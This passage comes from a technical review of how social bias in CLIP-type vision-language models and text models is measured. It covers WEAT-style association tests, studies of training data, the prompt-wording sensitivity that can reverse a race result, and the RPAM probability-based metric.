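The researchers then altered the pictures slightly and measured CLIP's gender bias again with a score called MaxSkew. For a neutral query such as "a photo of a doctor", MaxSkew divides the shares of men and women among the top results by the expected share of one half, then takes the logarithm of the larger ratio. If 60 of the top 100 pictures show men, MaxSkew is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, and if all of them do, it is 0.69. Blacking out a random 10% of the objects changed the score of one common version of CLIP by 16.6% on average, and the largest change in any CLIP model was 43%.

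Hirota and colleagues conclude that such tests measure responses to irrelevant features rather than gender bias. That conclusion is too strong for CLIP, because a 17% change leaves most of the score in place. But a change of that size is enough to alter the ranking of models with similar scores.

With synthetic faces, a researcher can change one feature and keep the rest the same. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used 18,000 generated portraits that varied independently in race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose. They measured how much each change affected a face's similarity to descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person". Smiling changed the similarity more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age. The largest differences were between individuals of the same race and gender, so the result of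 a test with only a few photographs per group depends heavily on who is in them.

A feature distorts a comparison between groups only if it affects the similarities and also differs between the groups. Smiling would do both if the young people in a collection smiled more than the old people. Lighting made little difference in the experiment by Hirota and colleagues, perhaps because it was almost the same for men and women in most of their collections.

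Even with better photographs, CLIP may place some groups' faces closer than others to a neutral phrase. Hausladen and colleagues found that Asian women's faces were closer than other groups' to "a photo of a person", and Black men's faces were further away. This general closeness cancels out when faces are the targets, because each face's score subtracts one similarity from another. It doesn't cancel out when a single phrase is the target and the faces are the attributes, as in the test with "immigrant", so part of that result could come from the words "a photo of someone". The finding about patriotism is safer for Asian women, because CLIP placed White faces closer to that phrase even though any general advantage would favor Asian women.

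### 131 models and 26 tests

Three models that differ in data, design and size at once can't show where a bias comes from. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 131 CLIP-type models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. Nine are OpenAI's originals, and other groups trained the rest with similar methods. The models have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters and were trained on 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs.

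All 26 tests use pleasantness as the attribute. They compare flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old people, in all four combinations of images and text. For the attributes, the researchers took the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated pictures from OASIS, a set of 900 pictures that 822 people had rated for pleasantness. They chose 50 words the same way from a dictionary of rated words and put them into six templates such as "This is the word ...". The table gives the average effect size across models and tests, with its standard deviation.

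| More pleasant group expected from human tests | Average d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers (over insects) | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments (over weapons) | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Women (over men) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| European Americans (over African Americans) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Young people (over old people) | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Of the 3,406 effect sizes, 79% were above zero, which is the direction found in people. The average for age was almost zero because it combines opposite results. Young people's names were closer to pleasantness in text-only tests, but old people's faces were closer when photographs were the targets. Ghate and colleagues suggest that old-fashioned names are too rare for the models to represent well. The race result also reversed, on average, when faces were the targets and words the attributes, which is the most obvious way to run a cross-modal test. Researchers who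 tested only names could therefore report the opposite bias from those who tested only faces, even in the same family of models.

The attribute pictures may contribute to these differences. The pleasant ones mostly show lakes, dogs and sunsets, while the unpleasant ones include two photographs of Ku Klux Klan rallies. A face's similarity to a Klan rally photograph could depend on race for reasons that have little to do with pleasantness.

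Ghate and colleagues used a regression to find what predicts the effect sizes, estimating each factor's contribution while holding the others fixed. They compared each family of training data with CC12M, which they expected to produce the least bias. CC12M contains 12 million image-text pairs, and its makers had replaced people's names with a "person" marker. For the two measures of size, the estimate is the change in d when the logarithm of the measure increases by one standard deviation.

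| Factor | Estimated change in d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DFN data | 0.61 | < .001 |
| CommonPool data | 0.40 | < .001 |
| Merged-2B data | 0.40 | .002 |
| WebLI data | 0.39 | .001 |
| DataComp data | 0.36 | .001 |
| OpenAI's data | 0.35 | < .001 |
| LAION data | 0.33 | .002 |
| MetaCLIP data | 0.31 | .005 |
| YFCC15M data | 0.23 | .028 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.06 | .037 |
| Number of parameters | 0.01 | .589 |

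Differences in architecture were associated with differences of 0.06 to 0.16 in measured bias, none of them significant at the study's threshold of .01. The effect of the number of training pairs was not significant either, though it would be at the more common threshold of .05. In 2022, Berg and colleagues had compared nine CLIP models and found that larger datasets went with less gender bias. The larger study does not support the idea that more data reduces bias, and it estimated a small effect in the opposite direction.

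The choice of data is clearly the best predictor, but seven of the nine families score between 0.31 and 0.40. Most of the difference comes from CC12M, which scores lowest, and DFN, which scores highest. DFN contains image-text pairs selected by a neural network trained to pick high-quality ones, and models trained on these pairs are unusually accurate. Since no one varied the selection method alone, the regression can't show that the filter caused the higher scores.

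The regression also doesn't show that DFN makes models more prejudiced, because it pools all 26 tests, and eight of them are about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. A dataset whose captions describe the pictures more accurately should strengthen a model's associations of every kind, including the one between flowers and pleasantness. A separate estimate for the social tests would be needed to tell whether DFN increases prejudice or just strengthens associations in general.

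The results for accuracy are similar. Ghate and colleagues correlated the effect sizes with the models' performance on 35 zero-shot tasks, most of them image classification. The correlations were between .71 and .82 for instruments and weapons, and between .44 and .69 for flowers and insects. So the human association of flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones tended to be stronger in more accurate models. For race, the study reports a significant correlation only in the image-only test (.35), and most of the results for race and age were not significant.

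The correlations for gender were negative, at −.51 with faces as targets and −.27 with text alone. A positive d here means that women are closer to pleasantness, so the more accurate models favoured women less. Ghate and colleagues describe this as a growing association of men with pleasantness. It could equally mean that the lean towards women was shrinking towards zero, which most people would call less bias. They write in their summary that bias is "often significantly correlated" with performance, but the strong correlations all come from tests without people in them.

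### How much of the bias is in the data

A regression on dataset names can't identify what in the data matters. That requires examining the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs used to train several CLIP models. The researchers could still access about 91% of the collection. A detection program found the people in the images, and classifiers labelled 199.9 million of these people by apparent gender and race.

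Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. Compared with the whole collection, pictures whose captions contained a crime-related word showed men 57% more often, Black people 51% more often, people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, and White people 22% less often. The race labels are rough, but the two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier.

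This matches the images CLIP retrieves. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to search a collection of faces for "terrorist" and got mostly Middle Eastern men. They found the same stereotype in a dataset used to train CLIP models.

Girrbach and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a measurement. For each of 2,261 words for roles and occupations, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared two numbers:

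- The bias in the data is the share of women in the pictures whose captions contain the word, counting only pictures that show either women or men.
- The bias in the model is the word's single-category effect size, with pictures of women and men as the attributes.

A linear fit on the first number explained 57% of the variation in the model's scores for synthetic faces, 64% for photographs of people from another dataset, and 71% for pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. It was weaker with a different word list, probably because that list has more adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

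Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias. The percentages describe how well the data predict which words lean towards women and which towards men, not how much bias the model added. If training had doubled the gap for every word, a straight line would fit just as well and the percentage would be the same. The model didn't necessarily cause the unexplained part, because some of it must come from labelling errors, words with several meanings, and associations that pass through other words.

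The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the test words with pictures of people who weren't White. So the best evidence that CLIP's associations come from its data covers only gender. LAION-400M is also not a fully independent source. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text didn't match well, so CLIP's similarity scores affected what later models learned from it.

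### Does a CLIP score have to reach the output?

CLIP classifies and retrieves images by cosine similarity, so a bias in the similarities seems likely to appear in its results. GPT-2 never uses cosine similarity to produce text, so a bias score based on it may be unrelated to what the model writes.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested this on two sizes of CLIP and on BLIP-2, a newer relative of BLIP. One of their experiments went like this:

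1. They took 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men. The images were blends of pairs of portraits from the Chicago Face Database.
2. Each image got an intrinsic score, based on its similarity to 25 very pleasant and 25 very unpleasant words.
3. The model then retrieved the 500 closest sentences for that image from a list of 20,000, each containing one word.
4. The researchers averaged the human pleasantness ratings of the retrieved words.
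5. Within each group, they correlated the scores from step 2 with the averages from step 4.

The correlation was .81 on average, so images with a more pleasant score mostly retrieved more pleasant words. It was .78 when retrieving pictures for group labels, .91 when retrieving group labels for pictures of scenes, and .78 when retrieving faces for ordinary words. The average over all 114 analyses, including 42 baseline checks, was .83. The link is much stronger in models without further training for a task. Earlier studies had found weak or inconsistent links in models with that training, which can add new associations.

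The correlation varies by group. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for group labels, it was .86 for White women but only .51 for Asian men and .53 for Black men. Ghate and colleagues suggest that these men are under-represented in the training data, but their evidence is how often the labels occur in Google's collection of books, which the models weren't trained on. They also report that larger models pass on more bias. For White women's faces, the correlation rose from .78 in the smaller CLIP to .88 in the larger one, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a general trend.

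A more important limit is that every correlation for a social group compares items within that group. It shows that when one image of a Black woman has a higher intrinsic score than another, it will usually retrieve more pleasant words, but not that a gap in intrinsic score between Black women and White women produces an equal gap in the output. The correlation within each group could be .81 whether all the images of one group retrieved less pleasant words than all the images of the other or the two groups retrieved equally pleasant words.

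The difference between two groups' association scores may not match the difference in their CLIP labels, even though both use the same similarities. Suppose faces in group X have a similarity of .25 to "a friendly person" and .23 to "an unfriendly person", while faces in group Y have .25 and .24. X has a stronger association with "friendly" than Y, but CLIP assigns the closest label, so it labels everyone friendly. Now suppose X has .250 and .249, and Y has .249 and .250. The gap between the groups is much smaller, but CLIP labels all of X friendly and all of Y unfriendly.

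Adding a label can also change the result. OpenAI found that adding the label "child" reduced CLIP's offensive classifications of young people. Rewording a label changes its vector, which changes both the association score and the model's output.

Search results depend on the top of a ranking, whereas association tests use averages. Suppose pictures of 100 men all have a similarity of .25 to "a photo of a doctor", while half the pictures of 100 women have .27 and half have .21. The men's average is higher (.25 against .24), but the first 50 results are all women. Search also compares different pictures with one text, so a group whose pictures are closer to every caption has an advantage. That advantage cancels out in an association test with faces as targets.

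The argument from cosine similarity applies only to systems that use it to produce their answers. BLIP can also write text, and Wolfe and Caliskan asked a version trained to answer questions whether each person in the Chicago Face Database was American. It answered yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latina and Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. Yet in BLIP's vectors, the phrase about immigrants had a stronger association with Black faces (−1.50) and Latina and Latino faces (−1.38) than with Asian faces (−1.03), each compared with White faces. The scores correctly predicted the direction of the difference from White people for all three groups, but not how rarely BLIP would answer yes for Asian people.

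Wolfe and Caliskan also used CLIP to guide an image generator, which repeatedly altered portraits to make them more similar to "an American person". Black people's foreheads became 35% brighter, which fits the association between American and White. But White people's foreheads also became about 16% brighter, so some of the change may come from the generator rather than the word "American". Repeating the test with "a person" would help to separate the two effects.

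### Using CLIP to measure other systems

CLIP can turn any picture into a vector, so researchers also use it to test systems whose own vectors they can't see. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's video generator in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*. They generated 3,660 five-second videos, 30 for each concept, from prompts such as "A video of the face of a doctor on a gray background". They used CLIP's image encoder to turn a frame from every quarter of a second into a vector, then averaged the 20 vectors to represent the video. They then ran the usual association test with these video vectors in place of word vectors.

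Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, with an effect size of 1.54. The same was true of European Americans compared with African Americans (1.13) and of women compared with men (1.07). Across 17 occupations, the association with men correlated at .93 with the percentage of men in the job in the United States. Across seven academic awards, the association with European Americans correlated at .99 with the percentage of winners who weren't Black, but five of the awards have had at most one Black winner, so this correlation depends almost entirely on the Nobel prizes for peace and literature.

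The results on pleasantness show the circularity most clearly. When the prompt asks for an African American man, Sora should show one, and CLIP then measures how close his face is to videos of "peace", "filth" and so on. If CLIP itself places Black faces further from pleasant scenes, a generator that portrayed every group equally favorably would still get a biased score. Sora may add some bias of its own, for example if the people in its videos of "friend" are mostly White, but the effect size doesn't separate Sora's bias from CLIP's.

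Sun and colleagues checked the method on ten subjects from OASIS, including lakes, rainbows, war and garbage dumps. The videos' scores correlated at .91 with human ratings of the subjects. This confirms that CLIP can distinguish lakes from garbage dumps, but a bias in how it represents faces would not affect the result.

The occupation results are less exposed to this problem, because the prompts didn't mention race or gender and people could look at who appeared. Human annotators agreed with the direction of CLIP's significant results. They also found that more than 27 of the 30 videos of doctors showed men, even though the effect size for gender was −0.04, which would normally mean no association. Sun and colleagues blame the mismatch on details such as clothing. When they replaced the comparison videos of men and women with videos of male and female doctors, the effect size rose above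 0.8.

A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that men and women appear equally often. This also affects Sun and colleagues' test of prompts that ask Sora to avoid stereotypes, which treats effect sizes between −0.2 and 0.2 as neutral. The original videos of doctors would already have counted as neutral. Counting the men and women in the videos would show directly whether they appear equally often. Pleasantness can't be counted, but a researcher could run the same test on matched photographs of real people to see how much of the effect CLIP produces without Sora.

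## How a prompt can reverse a CLIP result

A cross-modal test in CLIP compares pictures with words, and the researcher can enter each word alone, as in "peace", or within a phrase, as in "a picture that brings to mind peace". *ML-EAT* ran five tests both ways on one model. In the race test, the bias was significant with both wordings but in opposite directions.

### The five tests

The researchers used CLIP-ViT-L14-336, the best-performing version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained. The targets were pictures from an earlier adaptation of WEAT to image models, and the race test used WEAT's own pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. The researchers picked five tests that had a positive, significant effect size when the attribute words were used without a prompt. They then put each attribute word into the prompt "a picture that brings to mind [word]" and reran the tests with the same pictures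 and model.

The first four rows of the table are for the race test, where X is pictures of White people and Y is pictures of Black people. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| | Bare words | "a picture that brings to mind ..." |
|---|---|---|
| White compared with Black (Level 1) | 1.05* | −1.20* |
| White people's pictures alone (Level 2) | −1.27* | −0.94* |
| Black people's pictures alone (Level 2) | −1.40* | −0.87* |
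| EAT pattern | B-Uniform | B-Uniform |
| Significant Level 1 results in the five tests | 5 | 3 |

(*ML-EAT* marks some negative effects as significant, so it evidently tests both directions, unlike the permutation test of 2017.)

Both tests that lost significance were about gender. All five tests kept the same EAT pattern, the label for which groups are significantly associated with which attribute.

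Both race results are far from zero. When measured against the spread within each group, 1.05 becomes about 1.2 and −1.20 becomes about −1.5. If the scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve, a random picture of a White person would score as more pleasant than a random picture of a Black person about 81% of the time with bare words and about 14% with the prompt. A researcher who tried only one wording would have had no reason to doubt the result.

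The loss of significance in the gender tests is weaker evidence. The researchers chose the five tests because they were significant with bare words, so some of those scores were probably high by chance and would have been lower in any other condition. A small change in d can also move a result across the .05 threshold. Choosing tests this way makes smaller effects likely, but it doesn't explain a significant effect in the opposite direction.

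### Both groups are closer to the unpleasant words

The Level 2 scores are negative for both groups in both conditions, which means that pictures of both groups are closer to "unpleasant" than to "pleasant", with or without the prompt. Neither 1.05 nor −1.20 therefore shows that the model associates one group with "pleasant" and the other with "unpleasant". The 1.05 means that, with bare words, pictures of White people lean towards "unpleasant" slightly less than pictures of Black people do, and the −1.20 means that they lean that way slightly more with the prompt.

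(Level 2 scores don't have to come out in the same order as Level 1, because each group's score has its own divisor. Here they do.)

Pictures of people may be close to unpleasant words for a reason that has nothing to do with people. In CLIP, images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. *DEFTS* (Zeng, 2026), a paper on classifying images from a few examples, gives this gap as a known reason why the text vector for a class is a poor stand-in for the average picture of that class. If the unpleasant words happen to lie slightly nearer to the image region than the pleasant ones, every picture will lean towards "unpleasant", including pictures of chairs. A Level 2 test on photographs of neutral objects could easily check this. Until someone runs it, B-Uniform may describe the two word lists better than it describes how CLIP represents Black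 and White people.

The raw similarities in *ML-EAT* don't help with the sign either, because they are rounded to two decimal places. The sign depends on this gap:

(White–pleasant − White–unpleasant) − (Black–pleasant − Black–unpleasant)

Rounding can move each of the four similarities by up to .005, so it can move the gap by up to .02. A real gap of .002 would disappear, yet d could be 1 or more if the scores of individual pictures varied by about the same amount.

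### How the wording changes the sign

The numerator of d is the dot product of two differences, one between the average image vectors of the two groups and one between the average vectors of the two word lists. Both conditions use the same pictures, so the prompt can change the numerator only by changing the second difference.

Take invented vectors with two numbers each. Let the average White picture minus the average Black picture be (0.02, −0.01), and let the average pleasant word minus the average unpleasant word be (0.10, 0.05) with bare words. The gap is then

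0.02 × 0.10 + (−0.01) × 0.05 = 0.0015

Now suppose that the prompt changes the text difference to (0.03, 0.09):

0.02 × 0.03 + (−0.01) × 0.09 = −0.0003

The sign changed even though the picture embeddings stayed the same. The prompt rotated the text difference by 45 degrees, which moved the angle between it and the picture difference past 90 degrees.

A small shift in the text vectors is enough to turn the text difference by 45 degrees. In the example, the difference moved by (−0.07, 0.04), a distance of about 0.08. A single word's vector of length one would be almost unchanged if it moved that far, with a cosine similarity of about .997 to its old position. But the difference between two averages is short, so a shift that is tiny compared with the vectors themselves can be large compared with the difference between them.

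The prompt also changes the number that the gap is divided by to get the effect size. Suppose each group has two pictures, one at the group's average plus (0.01, −0.002) and the other at the average minus the same amount. The scores of two pictures in the same group then differ by 0.0018 with bare words, but by only 0.00024 with the prompt. The effect size goes from 1.11 to −1.35, which is larger in magnitude even though the gap is only a fifth as big. The published −1.20 therefore doesn't show that the gap with the prompt is wider than the gap that gave 1.05.

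With fixed pictures, Level 1 depends only on the direction of the text difference. Changing the length of the difference multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves d unchanged.

This explains why much of what a prompt does doesn't change the result. Most of the change is probably the same for every word, since "a picture that brings to mind" must move both "peace" and "agony" towards texts about pictures. As with templates in text models, a shared shift largely cancels out because it moves the pleasant and unpleasant averages together.

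The prompt can reverse the difference through the part of its effect that varies from word to word, and this part could be large. For example, "a picture that brings to mind" is grammatical before "peace" but not before "happy". The prompt may also move a word towards the typical look of pictures of that concept. If it moved "agony" towards dark, dramatic photographs, a darker portrait would score as more unpleasant. CLIP does confuse darkness with race in at least one case. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025) searched a set of generated images for "picture that shows a black person". The best match was a dark silhouette, and no one with dark skin appeared in the set. Nobody has shown that a similar confusion affected the race test, but it would be easy to check by lightening and darkening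 the same portraits.

### One prompt, one model, one set of pictures

The comparison shows that a prompt can reverse a CLIP result, but not how often this happens, because it used only one prompt. Another caption might have left the effect at 1.05 or moved it to zero.

The choice of model matters about as much as the prompt. *ML-EAT* also ran the race test with bare words on three other CLIP models, which had effect sizes of −1.01, 0.25 and 0.52. Only the −1.01 was significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the significant bare-word result from the model discussed above. In all four models, both groups were associated with the unpleasant words.

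The negative sign may be the more typical one. In the comparison of 131 CLIP-type models described earlier, the race effect was also reversed on average when faces were the targets and words the attributes. But that study put its words into sentences, so we can't tell from its average whether the reversal comes from the models or the wording.

The third limit is the set of pictures. *From Global to Local* (2025) measured social bias in several CLIP models with several methods and concluded that the result depends on the data used to measure it. A different collection of portraits would change the picture difference, and the same turn of the text difference might not cross the right angle and reverse the result.

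The stability of the EAT patterns is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the scores themselves were stable. Scores of −1.27 and −1.40 are so far from the −0.2 threshold for an association with the unpleasant words that they can change a lot without changing the label. Here, the White group's score shrank by about a quarter and the Black group's by more than a third. A test with Level 2 scores near the threshold would be more likely to change its pattern.

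Which level is more robust varies between tests. In GloVe's race tests, changing the word lists affected Level 2 much more than Level 1, whereas in CLIP, the Level 1 result reversed and the Level 2 result kept its direction. Researchers need both measures because Level 2 detects changes that move both groups together, while Level 1 detects changes in the small difference between them.

### The case for bare words and the case for captions

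Either of the two conditions could reasonably be considered the correct one, so the reversal is more than a warning about bad technique.

The argument for bare words is that they keep the procedure closest to the earlier tests, which helps a researcher compare CLIP with people or with GloVe. Participants in an IAT see "peace" or "rotten" on the screen with no sentence around it, and the original WEAT used single words as well. Bare words also give the researcher fewer choices, which makes it harder to try prompts until one gives the expected answer. CLIP's vectors for single words do carry meaning, since Wolfe and Caliskan found that they agree well with human ratings of pleasantness.

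The argument for using captions instead of single words is that CLIP learned from images paired with text, much of it longer than one word, and people usually classify or search with phrases like "a photo of a dog". A single word can also be ambiguous. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failures in CLIP models, and one recurring kind involved labels with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

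For ordinary classification, captions help on average. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared bare class names with full caption templates on 11 image datasets. Average accuracy was 62.12% with bare names and 64.00% with templates. Templates raised accuracy most for pet breeds (81.92% to 88.36%), but lowered it for satellite images (46.38% to 42.38%) and textures (45.80% to 44.32%).

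Adding the template raised accuracy by an average of only 1.88 points, but it changed the labels of many more images than that. On average, 4.93% of the images went from a right label to a wrong one, so another 6.81% must have gone from wrong to right. At least 11.74% of the images therefore got a different label. An association test has no correct labels, so nobody can tell which of the changes caused by a prompt are improvements.

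Zhang and colleagues blame template–sample similarity, which is the similarity between an image and the template with its gap left empty. Images close to the empty template are closer to every completed prompt. In the satellite set, groups of images with higher template similarity were classified more accurately, with a correlation of .9. A picture that closely resembles a typical photo may just be easier to recognise, so the correlation doesn't prove that the template caused the errors. In an association test with pictures as targets, this general closeness cancels out.

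This is also why a correction used by Hausladen and colleagues wouldn't have prevented the reversal. They subtract each face's similarity to a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a person", from its similarity to a prompt with an adjective. This helps when comparing raw similarities between groups, but in the WEAT formula it subtracts the same number from the pleasant and unpleasant sides, so d stays the same.

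The evidence from classification supports wording prompts as captions for concrete things like dogs. The words in a pleasantness test are mostly abstract, and "a photo of loyalty" is not a typical caption. "A picture that brings to mind ..." fits abstract words better, but few people would write it under a photograph. So the prompted condition in *ML-EAT* only partly tests CLIP on the kind of language it was trained on.

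The choice of wording should depend on the question. Someone auditing an image search engine should use the phrases its users type, regardless of the score with single words. There is good reason to start with single words when comparing CLIP with the human IAT. A general statement such as "CLIP associates White people with pleasantness" covers both cases, so it should hold in both, but for this model it does not.

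### Why a template can leave classes separable and still reverse a bias

Words that describe an image's format affect CLIP's similarity scores. In *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026), adding a phrase such as "a 360 degree view of" significantly raised the similarity between captions and panoramic images in every CLIP model tested. Words like "photo" and "picture" probably work in the same way, so the wording of a caption-like prompt would affect the score along with the word being tested.

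Yet one recent result seems to suggest that templates hardly matter. Zeng compared three ways of writing the class names for 12 sets of images: the name alone, "a photo of a [class]", and templates written by hand for each set, such as "a photo of a [class], a type of flower". The experiment measured two things:

- **Zero-shot accuracy**, which rose steadily as the templates got better.
- **Separability**, which doesn't use the text vectors as labels. Zeng kept only the part of each image vector that lies in the space spanned by the text vectors, meaning everything that can be built by scaling and adding them. A simple classifier then averaged the images of each class and gave every new image the label of the nearest average. Its accuracy changed much less from one template to another.

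The second result was guaranteed for ImageNet, the largest set, because its 1,000 class names span the whole of CLIP's vector space however they are worded. The result is informative for the other sets, which have between 10 and 397 classes. The template changes where CLIP's text vectors point, but the vectors still cover the directions in which the classes differ.

An association test doesn't benefit from this stability. Zeng shows that zero-shot classification depends only on the part of an image vector that lies in the space spanned by the class names. With 100 classes, that space can have up to 100 directions. WEAT uses only one direction, the difference between the pleasant and unpleasant averages, and ignores the rest of the image vector. Two templates can span nearly the same space but give different pleasant-unpleasant directions within it. CLIP can therefore distinguish the same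 groups equally well with both prompts but rank them in opposite orders on the test.

Similar prompts don't guarantee similar results either. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, had a detection program find the people in 263 photographs and then let CLIP pick the one that best matched a prompt. "A person" and "a human" have a text similarity of .94, but CLIP picked different people for them in 17% of the photographs. That figure is low if anything, because some of the photographs contained only one person to pick. Across 15 pairs of prompts, text similarity explained 34% of the variation in how often the choices differed. (Most of these pairs weren't synonyms. They included "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", which ought to give different answers.)

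The evidence is mixed for models that answer questions about images. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked five of them about people's traits and found that the average probability of "yes" depended significantly on how the question was phrased. This is only indirect evidence about bias, because a phrasing can make "yes" equally more likely for everybody without changing the difference between groups. In *VIGNETTE* (2025), the answers to two paraphrases of each prompt mostly matched the original answers fully or partly. A partial match is a lenient standard, though, and a gap of .001 between two groups could change sign without affecting whether the answers match.

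Eschner and colleagues compared ungrammatical prompts such as "formal wear person" with corrected ones such as "person with formal wear". CLIP's similarity scores had much the same distribution for both, but the ungrammatical prompts separated two sets of pictures less clearly. They tried only a couple of examples and call the test exploratory. If the finding holds, phrases like "brings to mind happy" would mainly weaken a test, and bad grammar alone would not reverse its result.

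### Averaging over prompts

CLIP's developers introduced a standard remedy for sensitivity to prompt wording, which is to average over many prompts. An association test can do this in two ways, and they can give results with opposite signs.

In the invented example, the text difference was (0.10, 0.05) with bare words, giving an effect size of 1.11, and (0.03, 0.09) with the prompt, giving −1.35. Averaging the effect sizes gives −0.12, or practically no bias. Averaging the text differences first gives (0.065, 0.07), which produces an effect size of 0.88, a large bias in favour of the first group. The results differ because only the second method gives more weight to the prompt with the wider gap. Readers therefore can't interpret a result "averaged over prompts" unless the paper specifies which method it used.

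Averaging across prompts can also remove a real signal. Deka and colleagues found that it tended to favor regions that matched every prompt moderately well over regions that matched one prompt closely. They used examples to argue that this makes the choices worse, but did not score the choices against correct answers. Their advice to report how much results vary across prompts is sound regardless.

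Shrestha and colleagues found a clear case of this in a text model, BERT-large. They used two kinds of template, which they call direct and indirect. For traits related to empathy, the gender score was 2.49 with the indirect templates and 0.07 with the direct ones. Pooling them gave 0.99, which is not close to either score. For serenity, the two scores even had opposite signs (1.95 and −0.32), and the pooled score was 0.47.

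### A design that could settle the race result

A study could find out whether the reversal in *ML-EAT* was a quirk of one prompt. It would need to keep the pictures fixed and vary the wording systematically. *Seeing Is Locating* did something similar with language models, rating the same 500 places with an original prompt and four rewordings, to check whether the low bias of one model was specific to the published wording. It wasn't. For CLIP, the steps might be:

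1. Write about twenty prompts in advance, in three families: bare words, descriptions ("a photo of ...") and evocations ("a picture that brings to mind ..."). Give each word a form that fits the grammar, such as "happiness" for "happy".
2. Check every prompt on pictures without people. The OASIS collection has human ratings of pleasantness, so a prompt that can't tell a lake from a garbage dump can be dropped before anyone looks at the race result.
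3. Run the prompts that pass on several CLIP models and several sets of portraits. Add photographs of neutral objects, to see whether everything leans towards "unpleasant", and lighter and darker copies of the portraits.
4. For each prompt, report Levels 1 and 2, the raw gap to at least four decimal places, and the angle between its text difference and the one for bare words.
5. Estimate the average gap and, separately, how much the gap varies between prompts.

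The last step can use a simple model:

gap for prompt p = average gap + deviation of prompt p

Suppose that twenty prompts have an average gap of 0.0005 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.0015. The standard error of the average is 0.0015 / √20, or about 0.0003, so the data are compatible with an average of zero. With 200 prompts and the same figures, the standard error would be about 0.0001 and the average would be clearly positive. Adding prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, so if the gaps are normally distributed, a new prompt would still reverse the sign about 37% of the time.

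If nearly all the prompts that passed step 2 agreed on the sign in most of the models and sets of portraits, "CLIP associates this group more with pleasantness" would be a fair description, and any prompt that disagreed would need explaining. If the sign depended on the prompt family, with bare words giving one sign and captions the other, the report should give two results, which would have different uses. If the signs were scattered within every family, the race test would give no overall direction for these models, however small the p-value for any one prompt.

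## Measuring associations from word probabilities and chat answers

Most people care about a bias score because they expect it to predict how a model will treat people. In CLIP, which retrieves pictures by the same cosine similarity that the test uses, the scores predict the output fairly well. In text models, they predict it much less well. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared association scores for word vectors with bias in systems built on those vectors and found no reliable correlation. Hodel and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 that also found that measurements inside a model only weakly predict its behaviour.

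The link between a model's test score and its behavior on a task could be weaker because GPT-2, unlike CLIP, doesn't use cosine similarity to produce its output, or because further training for the task has changed the model's associations. The test and the task may also concern different associations. For example, a score for how strongly a model associates names with pleasant words has no obvious bearing on whether it assumes that a nurse is a woman.

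Because of this weak link, and because many models' vectors aren't public, researchers have also turned to the probabilities a model gives to possible next words and the answers a chat model writes.

### RPAM: from next-word scores to an effect size

In July 2026 Hodel and colleagues published the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM), which keeps the WEAT formula but replaces cosine similarity with the model's next-word predictions. It works like this:

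1. Put a target word into a template, such as "These words are associated: rose and".
2. Read the score that the model gives to each attribute word as the next word. A language model computes such a score for every token in its vocabulary before it turns the scores into probabilities.
3. Turn the scores of the attribute words alone into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. Average the shares of the words in A, average those of the words in B, and subtract. The result is the target word's score, s(t, A, B).
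5. Put these scores into the usual formula for d.

If z(v, t) is the model's score for attribute word v after target word t, the third step is

p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / sum of exp(z(u, t)) over all attribute words u

This is the same as rescaling the ordinary next-word probabilities so that the attribute words' probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that GPT-2 gives "peace" a probability of .002 and "ugly" .001 after "rose", but only .00002 and .00001 after the rarer word "gladiola". The pleasant word is twice as likely in both cases, so both flowers get shares of .67 and .33, even though the difference between the unscaled probabilities is a hundred times larger for "rose". On the list of 399 words that students rated for pleasantness, GPT-2's RPAM scores correlated with the ratings at .79 with one template and .85 with another. Without the rescaling, the correlations were −.37 and .02.

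The score simplifies when the two attribute lists are equally long, as they are in all ten classic tests. Let P be the total share that goes to the words in A, which leaves 1 − P for B. With n words in each list, the two averages are P/n and (1 − P)/n, so

s(t, A, B) = (2P − 1) / n

The constants cancel out of the effect size. RPAM therefore compares just one number per target word, the probability that the next word comes from A, given that it comes from one of the two lists. (This is exact only if the model has a single token for every attribute word. GPT-2 splits about 5% of them.)

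A common attribute word can therefore dominate the result. If "family" has most of the total probability of its list after every name, the career and family test mostly measures associations with that one word, whereas WEAT gives all eight words equal weight. A researcher can check for this by dropping the most probable word and rerunning the test.

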